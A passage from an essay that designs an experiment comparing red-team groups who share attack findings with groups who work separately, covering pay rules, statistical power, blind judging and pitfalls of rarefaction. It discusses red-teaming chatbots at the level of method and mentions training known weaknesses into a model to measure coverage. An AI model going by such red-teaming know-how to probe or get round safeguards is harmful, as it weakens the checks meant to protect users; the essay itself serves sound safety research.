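Every group would attack the same frozen system with the same tools, instructions and number of attempts, say 3,000 messages. The instructions have to match because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, two exercises that test the same system for the same harm can have instructions with almost nothing in common. Pay also has to be the same. One rule that works under all three policies is to pay the group for each distinct failure and divide the money equally, so that no member earns more by copying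 or keeping secrets. Equal shares may tempt people to slack, but the fixed number of attempts limits the effect.

**Why the group counts as one result.** Members of a sharing group influence each other. If one tester discovers a trick on Monday, all six may be using it by Tuesday, and treating their six successes as six separate pieces of evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is. For an average of individual scores, statisticians allow for this with the formula

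effective number of testers = actual number / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where m is the size of a group and r is the correlation between members' results. With 66 testers in groups of six and a correlation of 0.5, the evidence is worth only about 19 independent testers. Coverage makes the point more simply, since it belongs to the group and no member has a coverage score of her own. By this standard, the TopCoder contest had 733 members and three results.

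The number of groups depends on how much they vary by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two policies, at the usual 5% level of significance, a common rule of thumb is

groups per policy = 16 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation between groups under the same policy and d is the difference to detect. Suppose groups find about 50 distinct failures, with a standard deviation of eight. Detecting a difference of ten failures takes 11 groups per policy, or 198 people in all. Detecting a difference of five takes 41 groups per policy, or 738 people.

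Giving the testers a short solo test beforehand would reduce the number of groups needed. The researchers could use the scores to form sets of three evenly matched groups and assign one group from each set to each policy. If the scores predicted half of the variation between groups, 21 groups per policy would be enough to detect a difference of five.

**Judging without knowing the policy.** Judges would receive the successful attacks from all groups in one shuffled pool, without names, dates or remarks such as "using Ben's trick". They would merge attacks that have the same cause and rate their severity. Two judges would assess part of the pool separately to measure how often they agree. If judges knew which attacks came from sharing groups, they might expect copies and merge attacks that have different causes.

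The pool should come from the complete log of attempts, because testers who can see a list won't report what is already on it. CSET notes that many tools reduce such logs to summary figures, which hide the differences between individual prompts. More than half of the tools it surveyed used an AI model to score responses, and none had a built-in way for people to do it, so the researchers would probably have to add human scoring themselves. They could also train a few known weaknesses into the model before the trial. They could then measure coverage of those weaknesses exactly, regardless of what the judges decided about the rest, though planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

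**Comparing groups that file different numbers of reports.** When ecologists catch more insects in one field than in another, they use *rarefaction* to estimate how many species each field would have shown if the catches had been the same size. This method can mislead in a trial of sharing. In the earlier example of duplicate rates, a separated group filed 60 reports of 30 distinct failures, and a sharing group filed 36 reports of 27. Suppose each of the 30 failures had two reports. A random sample of 36 of the 60 reports would have a 24/60 × 23/59, or about 16%, chance of missing both reports of a given failure, so it would contain about 25 distinct failures. The sharing group, with 27, would then seem to have done better, although it found fewer failures than the separated group in the same hours.

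Rarefaction favors the sharing group because that group leaves duplicates out of its reports. To compare coverage, the researchers should instead compare groups after the same number of attempts. If one group stops after 2,400 of its 3,000 messages, the researchers can cut every group's log at message 2,400 and count the distinct failures found by then. They should not draw 2,400 messages at random from the longer logs, because that would include attacks a group learned to write only near the end.

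The worst failure a group finds depends heavily on luck, so the researchers should decide in advance what counts as critical and compare the share of groups that find at least one critical failure. Even then, 198 people might not be enough to detect a difference. If 7 of 11 staged groups and 4 of 11 separated groups found a critical failure, chance could easily explain the gap.

The comparison should include the time and money spent on reading and judging reports as well as on testing. Suppose both groups in the example tested for 240 hours and staff needed 20 minutes per report. The sharing group's 36 reports would take 12 hours to process, and the separated group's 60 would take 20. If the sharing group spent the eight hours saved on more testing, it would find about one more failure at its average rate of one new failure every nine hours, and would still be two failures behind the separated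 group. With slower judging or more expensive experts, the result could change.

A trial on one chatbot would answer the question only for similar systems. Sharing should help most where failures have many variants or take several steps, so the researchers could repeat the trial on an AI agent with many tools and on a model with simpler defences. They could rehearse the trial quickly with AI testers, running hundreds of groups in the time it takes to recruit one group of people. The rehearsal would also show how much groups vary, which determines how many human groups the main trial needs.
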